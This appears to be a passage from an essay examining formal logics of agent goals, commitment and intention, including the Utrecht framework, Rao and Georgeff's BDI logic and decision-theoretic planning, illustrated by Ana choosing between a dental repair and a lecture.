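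The change also removed the agent's knowledge from the definition. Under the 1997 definition, Ana can have the goal of a repair without being sure that the dentist has a free appointment, as long as he has one. But under both definitions, she loses a goal as soon as it becomes impossible, even if she hasn't noticed. The 1997 definition requires the goal to be implementable in fact, and the earlier one requires her to know that it is, which in this logic implies that it is. If the dentist falls ill while Ana is on the tram, she immediately loses her goal, even though she hasn't heard the news. This is awkward because the goal is supposed to explain why she is on the tram.

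Meyer and colleagues leave selection out of their 2015 summary of the framework "for simplicity's sake", so a goal is anything desired, unfulfilled and realisable. If the two best worlds are the desirable ones, Ana again has both the repair and the lecture as goals, but not their conjunction, because she can't realise it. Logical truths still aren't goals. But without selection, every unfulfilled logical consequence of a goal is also a goal, since whatever makes the goal true also makes its consequences true. For example, anyone whose goal is to be painted green also has the goal of being either green or under a steamroller.

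### Contradictory wishes and conflicting goals

An agent with contradictory wishes must, in this logic, wish for everything. φ and ¬φ can both be true in all her desirable worlds only if there are no such worlds, and then every formula is trivially true in all of them. So if Ana wishes both to keep her tooth and to be rid of it, she also wishes for everything else, including the pain. Van Linder and colleagues remark that human agents will almost always have conflicting wishes. If these conflicts are contradictions, the logic implies that almost everyone wishes for everything.

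Most conflicts are milder than this, and the logic handles them well. The repair and the lecture clash only because of the timetable, and Ana's best world contains both. For wishes that contradict each other, we could give her several sets of desirable worlds, one for each thing she cares about, and say that she wishes that φ if φ is true throughout at least one set. She could then wish to keep the tooth and wish to lose it without wishing for a fire. She also wouldn't automatically wish for the two together, so the problem of the sandwiches would disappear. But the operator would no longer be normal, and she would still wish for the logical consequences of each wish.

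Van Linder and colleagues are not much troubled by such results. They say wishes are implicit, so the agent need not explicitly desire all of them, and passive, so they don't influence what she does until she selects one. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer add in *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents* that wishes "only play a subsidiary role to get to goals". Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg report in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* that van Linder also mentions the unwanted consequences in his thesis and accepts them as largely irrelevant to its purpose.

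This is a fair answer about logical truths, which never become goals anyway, but I find it less convincing about contradictions. In this construction, an agent's wishes are the only link between what she wants and what she pursues. If she wishes for everything, she can select anything false and implementable as a goal, including the pain, and what she wants no longer restricts her goals.

Van Linder and colleagues prove that an agent's goals are consistent. They call this highly desirable because it is hardly rational to try to fulfil contradictory wishes at the same time, but their proof doesn't depend on rationality. Ana can't have both the goal of a repair and the goal of no repair because a goal must be unfulfilled, and her tooth is already unrepaired. The theorem also rules out only having a goal together with its own negation. The repair and the lecture are both unfulfilled and each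 is implementable by itself, so if Ana wishes for both, she may select both and have two goals that she can't achieve together. Selecting the repair doesn't involve giving up the lecture, because the logic has no action for taking a formula off the list.

Van Linder and colleagues allow this on purpose, and say that it is easy to add a condition requiring chosen wishes to be implementable together. Their permissive version suits Bratman's player of two video games, who sensibly aims at two targets although he can hit only one, but it also lets Ana adopt both of her goals, even though she has nothing to gain from setting off for the surgery and the lecture hall at once.

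Dignum and colleagues expect an agent's goals to be achievable together as well as one by one. In their example, a software agent with a budget of 50 dollars has become obliged to buy three copies of the same book, at 40 dollars from Amazon, 35 from an eBay auction and 28 through a broker. It can afford any one copy but not two. If goals only had to be achievable one by one, the agent could have all three payments as goals.

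They propose to settle such conflicts by preference orderings, but the example supports three different orderings. The desire to spend little favours the broker, the penalties for not paying favour Amazon, and a norm of honouring public commitments first favours eBay. The agent can use a ranking to select a payment only once something has determined which of the three counts.

### What already holds

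Since a goal must be false now, Ana can't have the goal of keeping anything as it is. She would like her other teeth to stay sound, but this wish is already fulfilled because they are sound now. Similarly, if only the 16-world is desirable, she wishes not to suffer the pain of treatment, but she can't select that wish because she hasn't suffered the pain yet. Cohen and Levesque's achievement goals have the same limit.

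A defender could redescribe Ana's aim as "She has reached the evening without pain", which is false all day and becomes true if things go well, so it can be a goal. This works when there is a deadline, but it doesn't help with the aim of never losing another tooth, because no finite sequence of actions would complete that aim.

We also can't simply drop the condition that goals be unfulfilled, because it excludes logical truths and the proof that goals are consistent depends entirely on it. Without it, Ana could select "it will either rain or not rain" as a goal. If she had no desirable worlds, she could also select both that her tooth is sound and that it is unsound, since one is already true and she can bring about the other. Maintenance goals need a separate condition, perhaps that the thing would cease to hold unless the agent acted. That would let Ana aim to keep her teeth but not aim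 at a logical truth.

### Where the desirable worlds begin

Ana's wishes depend on the cut-off between desirable and undesirable worlds, which her utilities don't determine. The table lists her wishes for every possible cut-off, along with what she can select. It considers only the repair, the lecture, the pain and its absence, and includes "the repair or the lecture" only where she wishes for neither one by itself.

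| Lowest desirable world | What Ana wishes for | What she is able to select |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Repair, lecture, no pain | Repair, lecture |
| 13 | Repair, lecture | Repair, lecture |
| 10 or 7 | Repair | Repair |
| 6 or 3 | The repair or the lecture | The repair or the lecture |
| 0 | At least one of repair, lecture and no pain | Nothing, since she is not in pain from treatment yet |
| No world is desirable | Everything | Repair, lecture, pain |

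Van Linder and colleagues don't say where the line should be, because they take the set of desirable worlds as given. But they describe these worlds as "(more) desirable", which suggests a comparison with the world the agent is in. That comparison would fix the line without an arbitrary choice. Ana's present situation is worth 0, and six worlds are better. However, the only relevant wish that all six fulfil is that she gets the repair, the lecture or both. She doesn't wish for the repair itself, so she has no opportunity to select it. And if she reached her best world, no world would be better, so she would wish for everything.

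We might instead put the line at the best outcome she believes she can get. In Ana's case this is 7, which gives the right result, since she wishes for the repair and not for the lecture or the pain. But this depends on the numbers. If the lecture were worth 8, it would be her best option, and the desirable worlds would be those worth 18, 15, 10 and 8. The last of these contains the lecture without the repair, so again she would wish only for at least one of the two. She couldn't select the lecture, even though it would be the best thing she could do.

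Wherever we draw the line, the logic treats all the worlds above it as equally desirable. Doyle and colleagues complained that goals in planning programs can't express degrees of satisfaction or preferences among alternative goals, and the same is true of wishes. Suppose the 13-world is the lowest desirable one and Ana selects the lecture. She ends up with 6 when she could have had 7. She has chosen badly by her own preferences, but the logic doesn't reflect this because we lost the difference between 6 and 7 when we turned her utilities into a set of worlds.

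### Does preference explain selection?

Selection keeps the unwanted consequences of a wish out of Ana's goals and determines whether the repair or the lecture becomes a goal. In the model, selection is only a list of formulas, and the only rules about what goes on the list are the conditions on the select action. Two agents with the same wishes, abilities and circumstances can therefore have different goals. Van Linder and colleagues thus define goals from wishes and a second primitive, selection, and "strictly bottom up" amounts to the claim that every goal is also a wish.

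The definition does not by itself keep the pain out of Ana's goals. Suppose we consider only the three worlds she thinks may come about, and call the 7-world the only desirable one. She then wishes for the pain, it hasn't happened yet, and she can bring it about by going to the dentist. She can select it as freely as she can select the repair. It stays out of her goals only if the person building the model leaves it off the list, which he will do because he already knows she isn't after it. Rao and Georgeff's logic has the same fault, since the theorist had to know what Ana wanted before he could add the right worlds.

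A defender can answer that practical philosophy requires choosing among wants. When the lecture and the dentist tie at 7, Ana's preferences can't determine her goal, but with selection she can wish for both and choose one. On this view, it is a merit of the theory that two people with the same wishes can have different goals, because people with the same wants do make different decisions.

The defender can also point out that formal models seldom explain the states they describe. A set of worlds compatible with Ana's beliefs doesn't explain why she believes that repair hurts, and few logicians think it should. One reason to expect more from a list of choices is that van Linder and colleagues did so themselves when they objected to logics that took goals as primitive. Their logic explains more than those do, since Ana has no opportunity to select what she doesn't wish for. But when she wishes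 for several things, it explains her goal no better than Cohen and Levesque's set of chosen worlds did.

The argument from ties shows only that preferences sometimes leave a choice open, and that in those cases an unexplained selection is all we can ask for. The defender also needs the choice to be just as open when one option is better, which the argument doesn't show. Lorini follows rational choice theory in including a notion of choice that depends on what the agent believes and prefers. On this account, she should take the course of action whose consequences she ranks highest. With the original numbers, Ana should therefore go to the dentist, and selecting the lecture would be a mistake.

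We could add a similar rule to the Utrecht construction. When Ana selects, she may choose only wishes that she can achieve together, by a course of action at least as good as any other she believes is open to her. If several courses tie, she can choose any of them. The rule would apply only when she selects, so if the lecture became worth 8 an hour afterwards, she wouldn't break the rule by going to the dentist as planned. To state the rule, we need her full ranking of the outcomes, which the set of desirable worlds leaves out.

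Even this rule wouldn't determine Ana's goal. Suppose, in the free toothbrush example, that all her desirable worlds contain both the toothbrush and the repair. She can get both in one visit to the dentist, which is her best option. The rule allows her to select the repair, the toothbrush or both. In fact she selects only the repair, and the model can represent this correctly, which the tests based on rankings could not. But her place in the ranking is the same whichever she selects, so the rule implies that she should go to the dentist without determining her purpose in going.

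## Making, keeping and dropping a commitment

Once Ana has selected the repair, she has a goal, but she hasn't decided what to do. The last step of the Utrecht construction goes from goals, which are propositions, to commitments, which concern actions. Van Linder and colleagues describe a commitment as a promise the agent makes to itself to perform an action. They treat making and undoing such promises as actions too, like selecting a wish.

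### From a goal to a commitment

Write Kφ for "Ana knows that φ". Two definitions prepare for commitment, using the earlier notation for opportunity and ability:

- Can(α, φ) = K(⟨α⟩φ ∧ Aα). She knows that she has the opportunity and the ability to do α, and that φ will be true once she has done it.
- Intend(α, φ) = Can(α, φ) ∧ K Goal φ. She also knows that φ is one of her goals.

Suppose Ana can either catch the tram or cycle to the surgery, then walk in and sit down in the chair. By the second definition she intends both plans, because she knows that each would get her tooth repaired. Neither is an intention in Bratman's sense, since she hasn't decided on either plan and can't carry out both. Van Linder and colleagues call this a loose sense of intention and use it only as a precondition for committing. They write that "commitments are chosen intentions", so we should compare their commitments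 with Bratman's intentions.

An *agenda* records the actions to which Ana is committed in each world. The action of committing has three parts:

- Ana has the opportunity to commit herself to α if and only if she intends α for the sake of some formula on her list of choices.
- She is able to do so if and only if her agenda is empty.
- The result is that α joins her agenda, both in the actual world and in every other world compatible with what she knows.

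The second condition prevents her from having two separate commitments. Van Linder and colleagues impose it because they take being committed to α to mean having promised to do α *next*. If she had made two such promises, it would be unclear whether she should keep them at the same time or in turn, and what she should do if keeping the first undermined the second. They add that the framework could allow several commitments, though some of their theorems would need to be re-examined.

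This condition makes agglomeration easy to satisfy. Even if Ana has selected both the repair and the lecture, she can commit herself to a plan for only one of them. But the solution is drastic, because it also rules out compatible commitments. If she has committed herself to the dentist, she can't then commit herself to meeting a friend at five. She would have had to put both into a single plan from the start.

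### Two practical syllogisms

Van Linder and colleagues treat committing as an elementary form of practical reasoning and present their own syllogism alongside von Wright's. In their syllogism, an agent knows that φ is one of its goals and that the action α is "correct and feasible" with respect to φ, so it has the opportunity to commit itself to α. "Correct" means α would lead to φ, and "feasible" means the agent can do α.

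Their version, which they call simplified, is a different inference from the one they quote from von Wright. Its second premise concerns a sufficient means rather than a necessary one, and its conclusion is only an opportunity to form a commitment, not an intention.

The Utrecht rule lets Ana commit herself to taking either the tram or the bicycle. Von Wright's pattern doesn't apply to them, because neither is necessary. Like Kenny's practical inference, the Utrecht rule goes from an end to something that would bring it about, and it is just as permissive. Ana also has the opportunity to commit herself to catching the tram, giving all her savings to the driver and then seeing the dentist, because that plan would lead to the repair too, however much she would hate to lose the money.

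The rule is too weak for necessary means. Ana knows that she won't get the repair without going to the dentist, but nothing requires her to commit herself to going. She could have the repair as her goal all day, with an empty agenda, without violating any rule of the logic. So the logic doesn't guarantee means-end coherence. It ensures only that if she commits herself to a plan that leads to the repair, the visit is part of that plan.

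The partial plans that interested Bratman are also hard to represent. Ana can commit only to an action that she already knows will succeed. The action may be conditional, such as taking the tram if it is running and cycling otherwise, but she can't commit at breakfast to visiting the dentist and work out the journey later. We could treat "go to the dentist" as an atomic action, but then the logic couldn't represent her filling in the details.

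### Carrying a commitment forward

Every action takes Ana to a new world with its own agenda. If committing changed only her agenda at breakfast, she might no longer be committed once she was on the tram. So committing also updates the agendas of the worlds the plan will take her through.

Write ⟨α, s⟩ →ₐ ⟨α′, s′⟩ when a is the first step of α, doing it takes Ana from world s to world s′, and α′ is what then remains of α. Whenever α is on her agenda at s, the update puts α′ on her agenda at s′ and at every world that she can't tell apart from s′. Repeating this gives the following agendas for the tram plan:

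| Where Ana is | What is on her agenda |
|---|---|
| At breakfast | Catch the tram, walk in, sit down |
| On the tram | Walk in, sit down |
| In the surgery | Sit down |
| In the chair | Nothing |

Taken literally, the definition would leave the "empty action" as the last entry on Ana's agenda, so the agenda wouldn't be empty and she could never commit herself again. Presumably an empty remainder isn't meant to count as an entry.

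Ana is committed to α if, in every world compatible with her knowledge, the steps of α are the opening steps of some plan on her agenda. From this definition van Linder and colleagues derive several theorems, including these:

- If Ana is committed to an action, she knows that she is.
- If she is committed to α₁ followed by α₂, she is committed to α₁, and she knows that she will be committed to α₂ once she has done α₁.
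- If she is committed to doing α₁ if φ is true and α₂ otherwise, and she knows φ, then she is committed to checking φ and doing α₁.

The second theorem describes how people ordinarily work through a plan, but its proof has a gap. The proof assumes that after the first step Ana still knows she has the opportunity to take the next one, and the models don't ensure this. On the tram she may begin to wonder whether the surgery is locked. Walking in would then be impossible in one of the worlds she can't rule out, so by definition she is no longer committed to it, although it is still on her agenda.

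A more important limitation for Bratman's purposes is that the update follows only the steps of the plan. If Ana makes coffee before she leaves for the tram, she reaches a world that the update didn't cover, and she may have no commitment there. A telephone call could have the same effect. That is acceptable for a promise to do something next, but the point of planning ahead was to let her decide in the morning what to do in the afternoon. To do that here, she would have to include in her plan everything that happens in between.

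The logic also has no operator for what an agent actually does. Van Linder and colleagues leave one for future work and suggest combining it with penalties for agents that break their commitments. Ana can be committed to the visit and still stay at home, so the construction doesn't yet meet the requirement that intentions control conduct.

### Dropping it

Undoing a commitment has the same three parts as making one:

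- Ana has the opportunity to uncommit herself from α if and only if she is committed to α.
- She is able to do so if and only if she doesn't intend α for the sake of any formula on her list of choices.
- The result is that every plan beginning with α disappears from her agenda.

Van Linder and colleagues mean the inability to be a moral one, which they attribute to "loyal, diligent agents". Ana therefore can't uncommit herself from an action while she knows that it would achieve one of her known goals. They admit, following a comment by John Fox, that it is a simplification to treat uncommitting as just removing a plan from an agenda. Someone who abandons a plan halfway may also have to undo what she has already done, as Ana would have to travel back from the surgery.

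Suppose that Ana has committed herself to the dentist and that, by the time she is on the tram, a change of speaker has raised the value of the lecture from 6 to 7.5, half a point more than the dentist. The rest of her plan would still lead to the repair. If she still wishes for the repair, it is still on her list, and she knows all this, she can't uncommit herself. The same would be true if the lecture were worth 60, because the definitions don't involve utility. She also can't release herself by taking the repair off her list, because the logic has no action for that.

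Staying with the dentist seems right when the lecture is worth 7.5, but not when it is worth 60. A defender could reply that such a large rise ought to change what Ana wishes for. Whether it does depends on the cut-off for desirable worlds. Suppose a world is desirable if it is worth at least 13. When the lecture is worth 7.5, only the two worlds with both the repair and the lecture are desirable, so she still wishes for the repair and remains bound. When it is worth 60, all four worlds with the lecture are desirable, and two of them lack the repair, so she no longer wishes for it. The repair is then no longer her goal, and she can uncommit herself.

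With this cut-off, the theory gives a sensible answer in both cases. But it would also keep her committed to the dentist if the lecture were worth 12, even though switching would then be worth the trouble. With a cut-off of 7, it would release her as soon as the lecture was worth 7. So the cut-off also determines how stubborn she is. The explanation for her release is odd too, because she wants a sound tooth as much as ever.

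The theorem also has a loophole. At breakfast Ana is committed to the tram plan, and therefore to its first step, catching the tram. Catching the tram doesn't repair her tooth by itself. So unless it achieves some other goal of hers, she can uncommit from catching it, and this removes the entire plan from her agenda. We can close the loophole by preventing her from dropping a first step while some plan on her agenda that begins with that step still leads to one of her goals.

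Once the loophole is closed, the rule is too strict about means. Suppose Ana has committed to cycling and it begins to rain. She would now rather take the tram, which would get her to the same chair. But cycling would still work, so she can't uncommit from it, and she can't commit to the tram until her agenda is empty.

Part of the trouble is that the agenda doesn't record what each action is for. Van Linder and colleagues say that a commitment should last until the agent has fulfilled the goals for which it was made, but the definition refers to all her present goals. If Ana had also selected the free toothbrush, she would have to go to the dentist even after she stopped wishing for the repair.

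They also want agents to be free to drop commitments that have become impossible. The definitions allow this when an agent loses an ability, so if Ana breaks her leg, she can uncommit herself and knows that she can. But the definitions don't allow it when she loses an opportunity. If she thinks the surgery may be locked, she is no longer committed to going in and so has no opportunity to uncommit herself, yet the plan stays on her agenda and keeps her from committing to anything else. This can't be intended, and a rule that removes from her agenda any plan she no longer knows to be possible would correct it.

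### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff offer three rules for dropping an intention, which describe three kinds of agent:

- A *blindly committed* agent drops an intention only when she has achieved it. If the dentist falls ill, Ana goes on intending to have the repair today.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops it when she no longer believes she can achieve it. Ana gives up the repair when she hears that the dentist is ill, but no rise in the value of the lecture releases her.
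- An *open-minded* agent also drops it when she no longer desires it. Ana can give up the repair if it stops being one of her goals.

Of these rules, the open-minded one is closest to the Utrecht rule, since both let an agent drop a commitment when she no longer has the goal or no longer believes she can achieve it. But the Utrecht rule commits Ana to a particular way of getting the repair, while these rules can apply directly to her intention to get it eventually. She can keep that intention and switch from the bicycle to the tram, provided she doesn't hold her intention to cycle just as firmly.

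Preference plays no part in the first two rules and only an indirect part in the third. Rao and Georgeff treat goals as a consistent set chosen from the agent's desires, but no principle connects that choice to how strongly she desires each thing. An open-minded Ana might lose the goal of the repair when the lecture becomes worth 7.5, or only when it becomes worth 60, or not at all. The theorist decides which by specifying her goals at each moment.

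Designers of agent programs have widely accepted the single-minded rule, probably because a program can often check whether it has reached its goal or can no longer reach it. Checking whether the goal is still worth pursuing is harder, because the program must compare it with everything else it might do.

### Goals that wait their turn

The rules above concern when an agent gives something up. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, are also interested in how she can return to it. Their agent has a list of goals in strict order of priority, which may conflict with one another or with what she knows. She works out which of them to pursue as follows:

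1. She starts with all the futures compatible with her knowledge.
2. She takes the goal with the highest priority. If some of these futures fulfil it, she discards the rest. If none does, she discards nothing and the goal is *inactive*.
3. She does the same with each of the other goals in turn, using only the futures that remain.

A *chosen goal*, the theory's version of an intention, is whatever is true in all the futures left at the end of the calculation. The agent keeps her inactive goals on the list and repeats the calculation after every event. In the paper's example, she wants, in order of priority, always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy. She knows that the PhD is incompatible with either of the others, so at first she pursues wealth and happiness. When she goes bankrupt, always being rich becomes impossible and the PhD becomes active, which makes happiness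 inactive.

Suppose Ana's goals are ranked by their separate values, with the repair first at 10, the lecture second at 6 and the absence of pain third at 3. Of the three futures she thinks possible, only the one with the dentist fulfils the first goal, so the other two goals are inactive. If the dentist falls ill, the repair becomes inactive and the other two become active, and she goes to the lecture without selecting it again. Because the futures are infinite, a goal can also be to keep something true forever, so Ana can have the goal of keeping her other teeth sound, which the Utrecht definition excluded.

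Ana's chosen goals include the pain and everything else she believes inevitable. Khan and Lespérance therefore define a narrower class of *primary* goals, each of which follows from a single active goal on the list. The pain isn't primary, because the goal of the repair by itself also allows futures with a painless repair, even though Ana knows these are impossible. Whatever follows logically from one primary goal is also primary, so "the repair or a fire" is a primary goal too. Khan and Lespérance say that primary goals are not closed under logical consequence, but their example shows only that the conjunction of two primary goals need not be primary.

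Khan and Lespérance also say that their agent maximises her utility, but their logic contains no utilities, only an order of priority in which each goal outweighs all the lower ones together. Ana's original numbers fit such an order, because the repair is worth 10 and the other two goals together are worth 9. If the value of the lecture rises to 7.5, it and the third goal are together worth 10.5, and going to the lecture is her best option. But the repair is still the most valuable single goal, so as long as her priorities follow the goals' separate values, she goes to the dentist. If the value of the lecture rises to 60, it becomes her top priority and she goes there instead.

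This is roughly the stability that Bratman wanted, since a small change doesn't alter her plan but a large one does. However, she switches at 10, the value of the repair without the pain, however much trouble it is to change plans. If the lecture became worth slightly more than 10 while she sat in the waiting room, she would leave. The logic doesn't reorder her priorities for her, either. She would have to drop the lecture as a goal and adopt it again at a higher level, and no rule determines when she should.

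Khan and Lespérance recognise that chosen goals in their theory are less persistent than Bratman's intentions. In the example, the agent drops the goal of being happy after going bankrupt, although she hasn't achieved it and still could. They describe her as an idealised agent who always has time to reconsider, and they would like the agent in a later version to reconsider only under specific conditions.

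They insist on a strict order because ties make choices unstable. In an earlier model by Shapiro and Brewka, several goals could have the same priority, and an agent's choice among them could change even though nothing relevant had happened.

Da Costa Pereira and colleagues proposed rules that use preference directly to settle conflicts between a new desire and what the agent already intends. As Khan and Lespérance state them, these rules also have trouble with ties. If the intention is at least as good as the desire, the agent's intentions stay as they are. If the desire is at least as good as every intention it conflicts with, it replaces them. When the desire and the only conflicting intention are equally good, both rules apply, and they contradict each other. Requiring the desire to be strictly better would remove the contradiction and make the agent keep her intention when there is a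 tie. Even then, any improvement, however small, would be enough to change her mind.

### Intentions in a database

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham treats an agent's intentions as entries in a database. A planner decides what to do and stores these intentions in one database, while a second contains the agent's beliefs. The logic is meant to keep the two coherent as their contents change. Each intention is to do something at a particular time, so Ana still intends to keep her three o'clock appointment after she makes coffee at noon.

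Later logics of this kind distinguish beliefs that don't depend on the agent's intentions from beliefs that assume she will carry them out. Ana might believe that the surgery is open, which doesn't depend on her intentions, and that she will be near it at four, which assumes she will keep her appointment. She can use the second belief to make further plans, such as meeting her friend at a café next door. If she drops the appointment, she has to give up that belief, but not the belief that the surgery is open.

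Icard, Pacuit and Shoham gave this view a formal model of action, belief and intention. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues extended it to several agents in *Collective Intention Revision from a Database Perspective* (2014) by adding a shared set of intentions, which records how one agent's intentions depend on another's. For example, a friend's intention to drive Ana to the dentist depends on her intention to go. The conditions they give for revising beliefs, individual intentions and collective intentions resemble the AGM postulates (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), a standard set of rules for fitting new information into one's beliefs without contradiction.

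Revision happens when the agent gets new information or the planner adds a new intention. Ana might learn that the dentist is ill, so that the appointment no longer fits her beliefs. Or the planner might add the lecture, in which case the agent gives up something that conflicts with it, here the appointment. A rise in the lecture's value, whether to 7.5 or to 60, has no effect until the planner responds to it, and these logics don't describe how the planner decides.

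In the single-agent case, every revision rule that satisfies the postulates corresponds to a ranking of possible states together with a selection function. The ranking orders states by how plausible the agent finds them, not by how much she likes them, and it determines what she believes after she learns something. The selection function determines which intentions she keeps when she can't keep them all. A designer could base this function on Ana's utilities, but one that always dropped the more valuable of two conflicting intentions would restore coherence just as well.

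## Adding probability and strength of desire

To keep the better of two conflicting intentions, an agent has to know how much each is worth to her, and usually how likely each is to succeed. Suppose Ana's treatment works with probability q and hurts either way. Going to the dentist then has an expected utility of 7q − 3(1 − q) = 10q − 3, which is greater than the lecture's 6 when q is above 0.9.

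At q = 0.95 the visit is worth 6.5, so she should go. In the Utrecht construction, however, she can't commit to going for the sake of the repair, because the Can predicate requires her to know that the action will succeed. The treatment fails in at least one world compatible with what she knows, and one such world is enough to rule out the commitment, however unlikely it is. Boutilier's normality ordering has the opposite fault, since the chance of failure makes no difference as long as success is normal.

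Weakening "knows" to "gives a probability of at least 0.9" works here only because the lecture is worth 6. If it were worth 3, Ana should go to the dentist whenever q is above 0.6. If her only alternative were to stay at home, she should go whenever q is above 0.3. How confident she needs to be depends on what she would gain, lose and give up by going. A logic with probabilities but no strength of desire would therefore still give the wrong cut-off.

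Ana could instead commit to the visit to achieve something it is certain to bring about, such as receiving treatment. But then a dentist who succeeds half the time would serve her goal as well as one who succeeds 95% of the time.

Some logics partly capture strength of desire by attaching degrees to desires. Tan and Pearl's (1994) framework in *Qualitative Decision Theory* lets a user state by how many degrees she desires one thing if another is true, and more specific desires override general ones. The framework also accounts for surprising worlds that are extremely good or bad, which Boutilier's method ignores.

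### From a decision tree to possible worlds

Rao and Georgeff add numerical probabilities and payoffs to their logic of belief, goal and intention. They also show how to translate a decision tree into it. A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, chance nodes, where something outside her control happens, and terminal nodes, each with a payoff. The translation works as follows:

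1. For each way a chance event could turn out, make a copy of the tree. In each copy, delete the chance node and join the action before it directly to what follows.
2. Repeat this until no chance nodes remain. Each copy now contains only choices and payoffs, and becomes a goal-accessible world.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the chance outcomes assumed in each copy, and give the product to the corresponding belief-accessible world.
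4. Apply a decision rule to find the best plan, and cut off the other branches. The trimmed copies are the intention-accessible worlds.

Ana doesn't seriously consider staying at home, so we can leave that option out of her tree. It remains a branch in her belief worlds. Rao and Georgeff's own example is a politician who believes he could retire but has no goal of doing so. With q = 0.95, Ana has two goal worlds:

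| World | Probability | Payoff of the dentist | Payoff of the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment would work | 0.95 | 7 | 6 |
| The treatment would fail | 0.05 | −3 | 6 |

Ana doesn't know which world she is in, so she has to keep the same branch in both. The dentist is then the better choice, by 6.5 to 6. Trimming each world separately would keep the better branch in each, which is the dentist in the first world and the lecture in the second. Ana would then plan to see the dentist if and only if the treatment would work. That plan is worth 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 6 = 6.95, but she can't carry it out.

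If she could learn from a free scan at noon whether the treatment would work, she could form a conditional intention and get the 6.95. The politician is in this position. He can keep his seat in the House of Representatives, worth 200 to him, or stand for the Senate, worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. By the rule of maximising expected value, he intends to commission an opinion poll, then stand for the Senate if most people approve and stay in the House if they don't.

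The intentions also depend on the decision rule. *Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. By this rule the politician intends to keep his House seat whatever a poll might show, and Ana intends to go to the lecture, since its worst case of 6 is better than −3. She would intend this even if the treatment worked 999 times in a thousand. Rao and Georgeff therefore label each intention with the rule that produced it.

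Everything the tree specifies about actions, probabilities and payoffs holds somewhere in the resulting model. Rao and Georgeff also prove that if a rule selects a course of action as best, the agent intends, by that rule, to have it as an option. The proof depends on an equivalence between deliberating with trees and deliberating with worlds, which they establish in a separate report.

The translation handles Ana's purpose less well. In this version of the logic, Rao and Georgeff require every goal world to correspond to a believed world, and every intention world to a goal world. Once Ana has decided, she has two intention worlds, each with only the dentist branch. She suffers the pain in both but gets the repair in only one. Since an agent intends only what is true in all her intention worlds, Ana intends the visit and the pain but not the repair. She doesn't even have the option of a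 repair as a goal, because no branch of the second goal world contains one.

Rao and Georgeff call these conditions very strong and relax them elsewhere. Under the relaxed conditions, a theorist could add a painless world so that Ana no longer intends the pain. But she still would not intend the repair, because even the relaxed conditions require some goal world to match the believed world where the treatment fails. Removing that world from her beliefs would solve the problem but also remove the 0.05 that the translation was meant to represent.

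Putting the purpose at an earlier stage would not explain why Ana is sitting in a dentist's chair. Rao and Georgeff suggest that the politician's tree could itself have come from an intention to be rich and famous, with means-end reasoning supplying the branches. But Ana's tree has a lecture branch, so it can't have come from an intention to get the repair. It would have to come from an intention such as having a worthwhile afternoon, which is too vague to explain why she went to the dentist.

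### Decision rules and types of agent

Decision theory and BDI models may have more in common than their vocabularies suggest. *How to decide what to do?* (Dastani, Hulstijn and Torre, 2004) compares these two approaches, qualitative decision theory and knowledge-based systems. All four represent information (as probabilities, knowledge or beliefs) and motivation (as utilities, goals or desires). Each also has a set of alternatives, which may be a short fixed list or the branches of a tree, and a way of reaching a decision.

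The main difference is that classical and qualitative decision theory use a decision rule to identify the optimal choice, while in BDI models and knowledge-based systems, relations among the agent's attitudes define an *agent type*, which constrains how she deliberates. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (2002), Dastani and van der Torre explain that an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires may conflict when she forms her goals, and that her type depends on how she resolves these conflicts. When the lecture becomes worth 8, Ana keeps her appointment if her intentions override her desires, and goes to the lecture if her desires override her intentions.

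An agent type therefore determines which attitude takes priority regardless of the stakes, while a decision rule compares the stakes but doesn't account for Ana having already made up her mind. Rao and Georgeff's translation needs both, since a decision rule selects the branch and the conditions on worlds determine what Ana can intend given her beliefs. At q = 0.95 those conditions allow both the dentist and the lecture, so without the rule she would have no reason to choose one over the other.

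In *What is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre try to connect optimal choice with goals more directly. Their agent has conditional desires in a strict order of priority. Her desire for y given x is *unreached* when she expects her decision to result in x but doesn't expect it to result in y. She chooses so that any desires left unreached are the least important ones. The paper defines her goals from her beliefs and desires so that she acts as if maximising the set of goals she achieves.

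Suppose Ana most wants her tooth repaired, then to attend a lecture, then to avoid pain. Going to the dentist means missing the lecture and being in pain, but she goes because the repair matters most to her and the lecture would leave the tooth unrepaired. This theory has no probabilities, so a 0.9 chance that treatment works makes no difference to her choice. Either she believes that treatment will repair the tooth, and she goes, or she doesn't believe this, and the lecture is better.

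### From goals to utilities

If an agent's preferences don't settle its goals, we can ask whether preferences can be derived from goals instead. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, start from the usual kind of goal in planning, a condition that should hold when the plan ends. They surveyed 67 conference papers on planning algorithms from 1992 to 1996, and 55 defined success this way. When outcomes are uncertain, the natural extension is to choose the plan most likely to achieve the goal.

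Haddawy and Hanks had proved earlier that this policy always agrees with maximising expected utility only if the utility function is a single step, with one value for every outcome that achieves the goal and a lower value for every other outcome. In Ana's case, a certain but painful repair is worth 7, while a gamble with a 0.99 chance of a painless repair, and otherwise no change, is worth 9.9. The gamble is better for her even though it is less likely to achieve the repair. To rule out such cases, all repairs must be equally good and, by similar reasoning, all outcomes without a repair must be equally good too.

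An agent with such a step function would skip the lecture for a one-in-twenty chance of a repair, since going to the lecture gives no chance of one.

Haddawy and Hanks replace the step with a richer function, which they build from a separate utility function for each goal and for the resources that a plan consumes. This allows for several things that a simple goal leaves out:

- Deadlines: an agent should finish by noon, but being slightly late is acceptable.
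- Partial success: delivering three tons of rock is better than delivering two, but delivering less than two is useless.
- Trade-offs between goals: if one of three library books is out on loan, it is still worth bringing the other two.
- Costs: an agent running errands should save fuel if fuel is expensive.

In Ana's case, a repair might be worth 10 points if she gets it by five o'clock and one point less for every hour after that, and a temporary filling might be worth 4. The separate functions are easy to combine if the preferences are independent, for example if she minds paying the tram fare just as much whether or not the treatment works. The goals also remain explicit, which lets a planner evaluate an unfinished plan. Without explicit goals, the planner might have to complete every plan and work out all the possible outcomes before comparing plans.

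However, the designer has to supply the numbers, because the utility function contains everything in the goal and much more. We can't infer from the goal "a repair by five" how quickly a repair loses its value after five, or whether a temporary filling is worth 4 or nothing.

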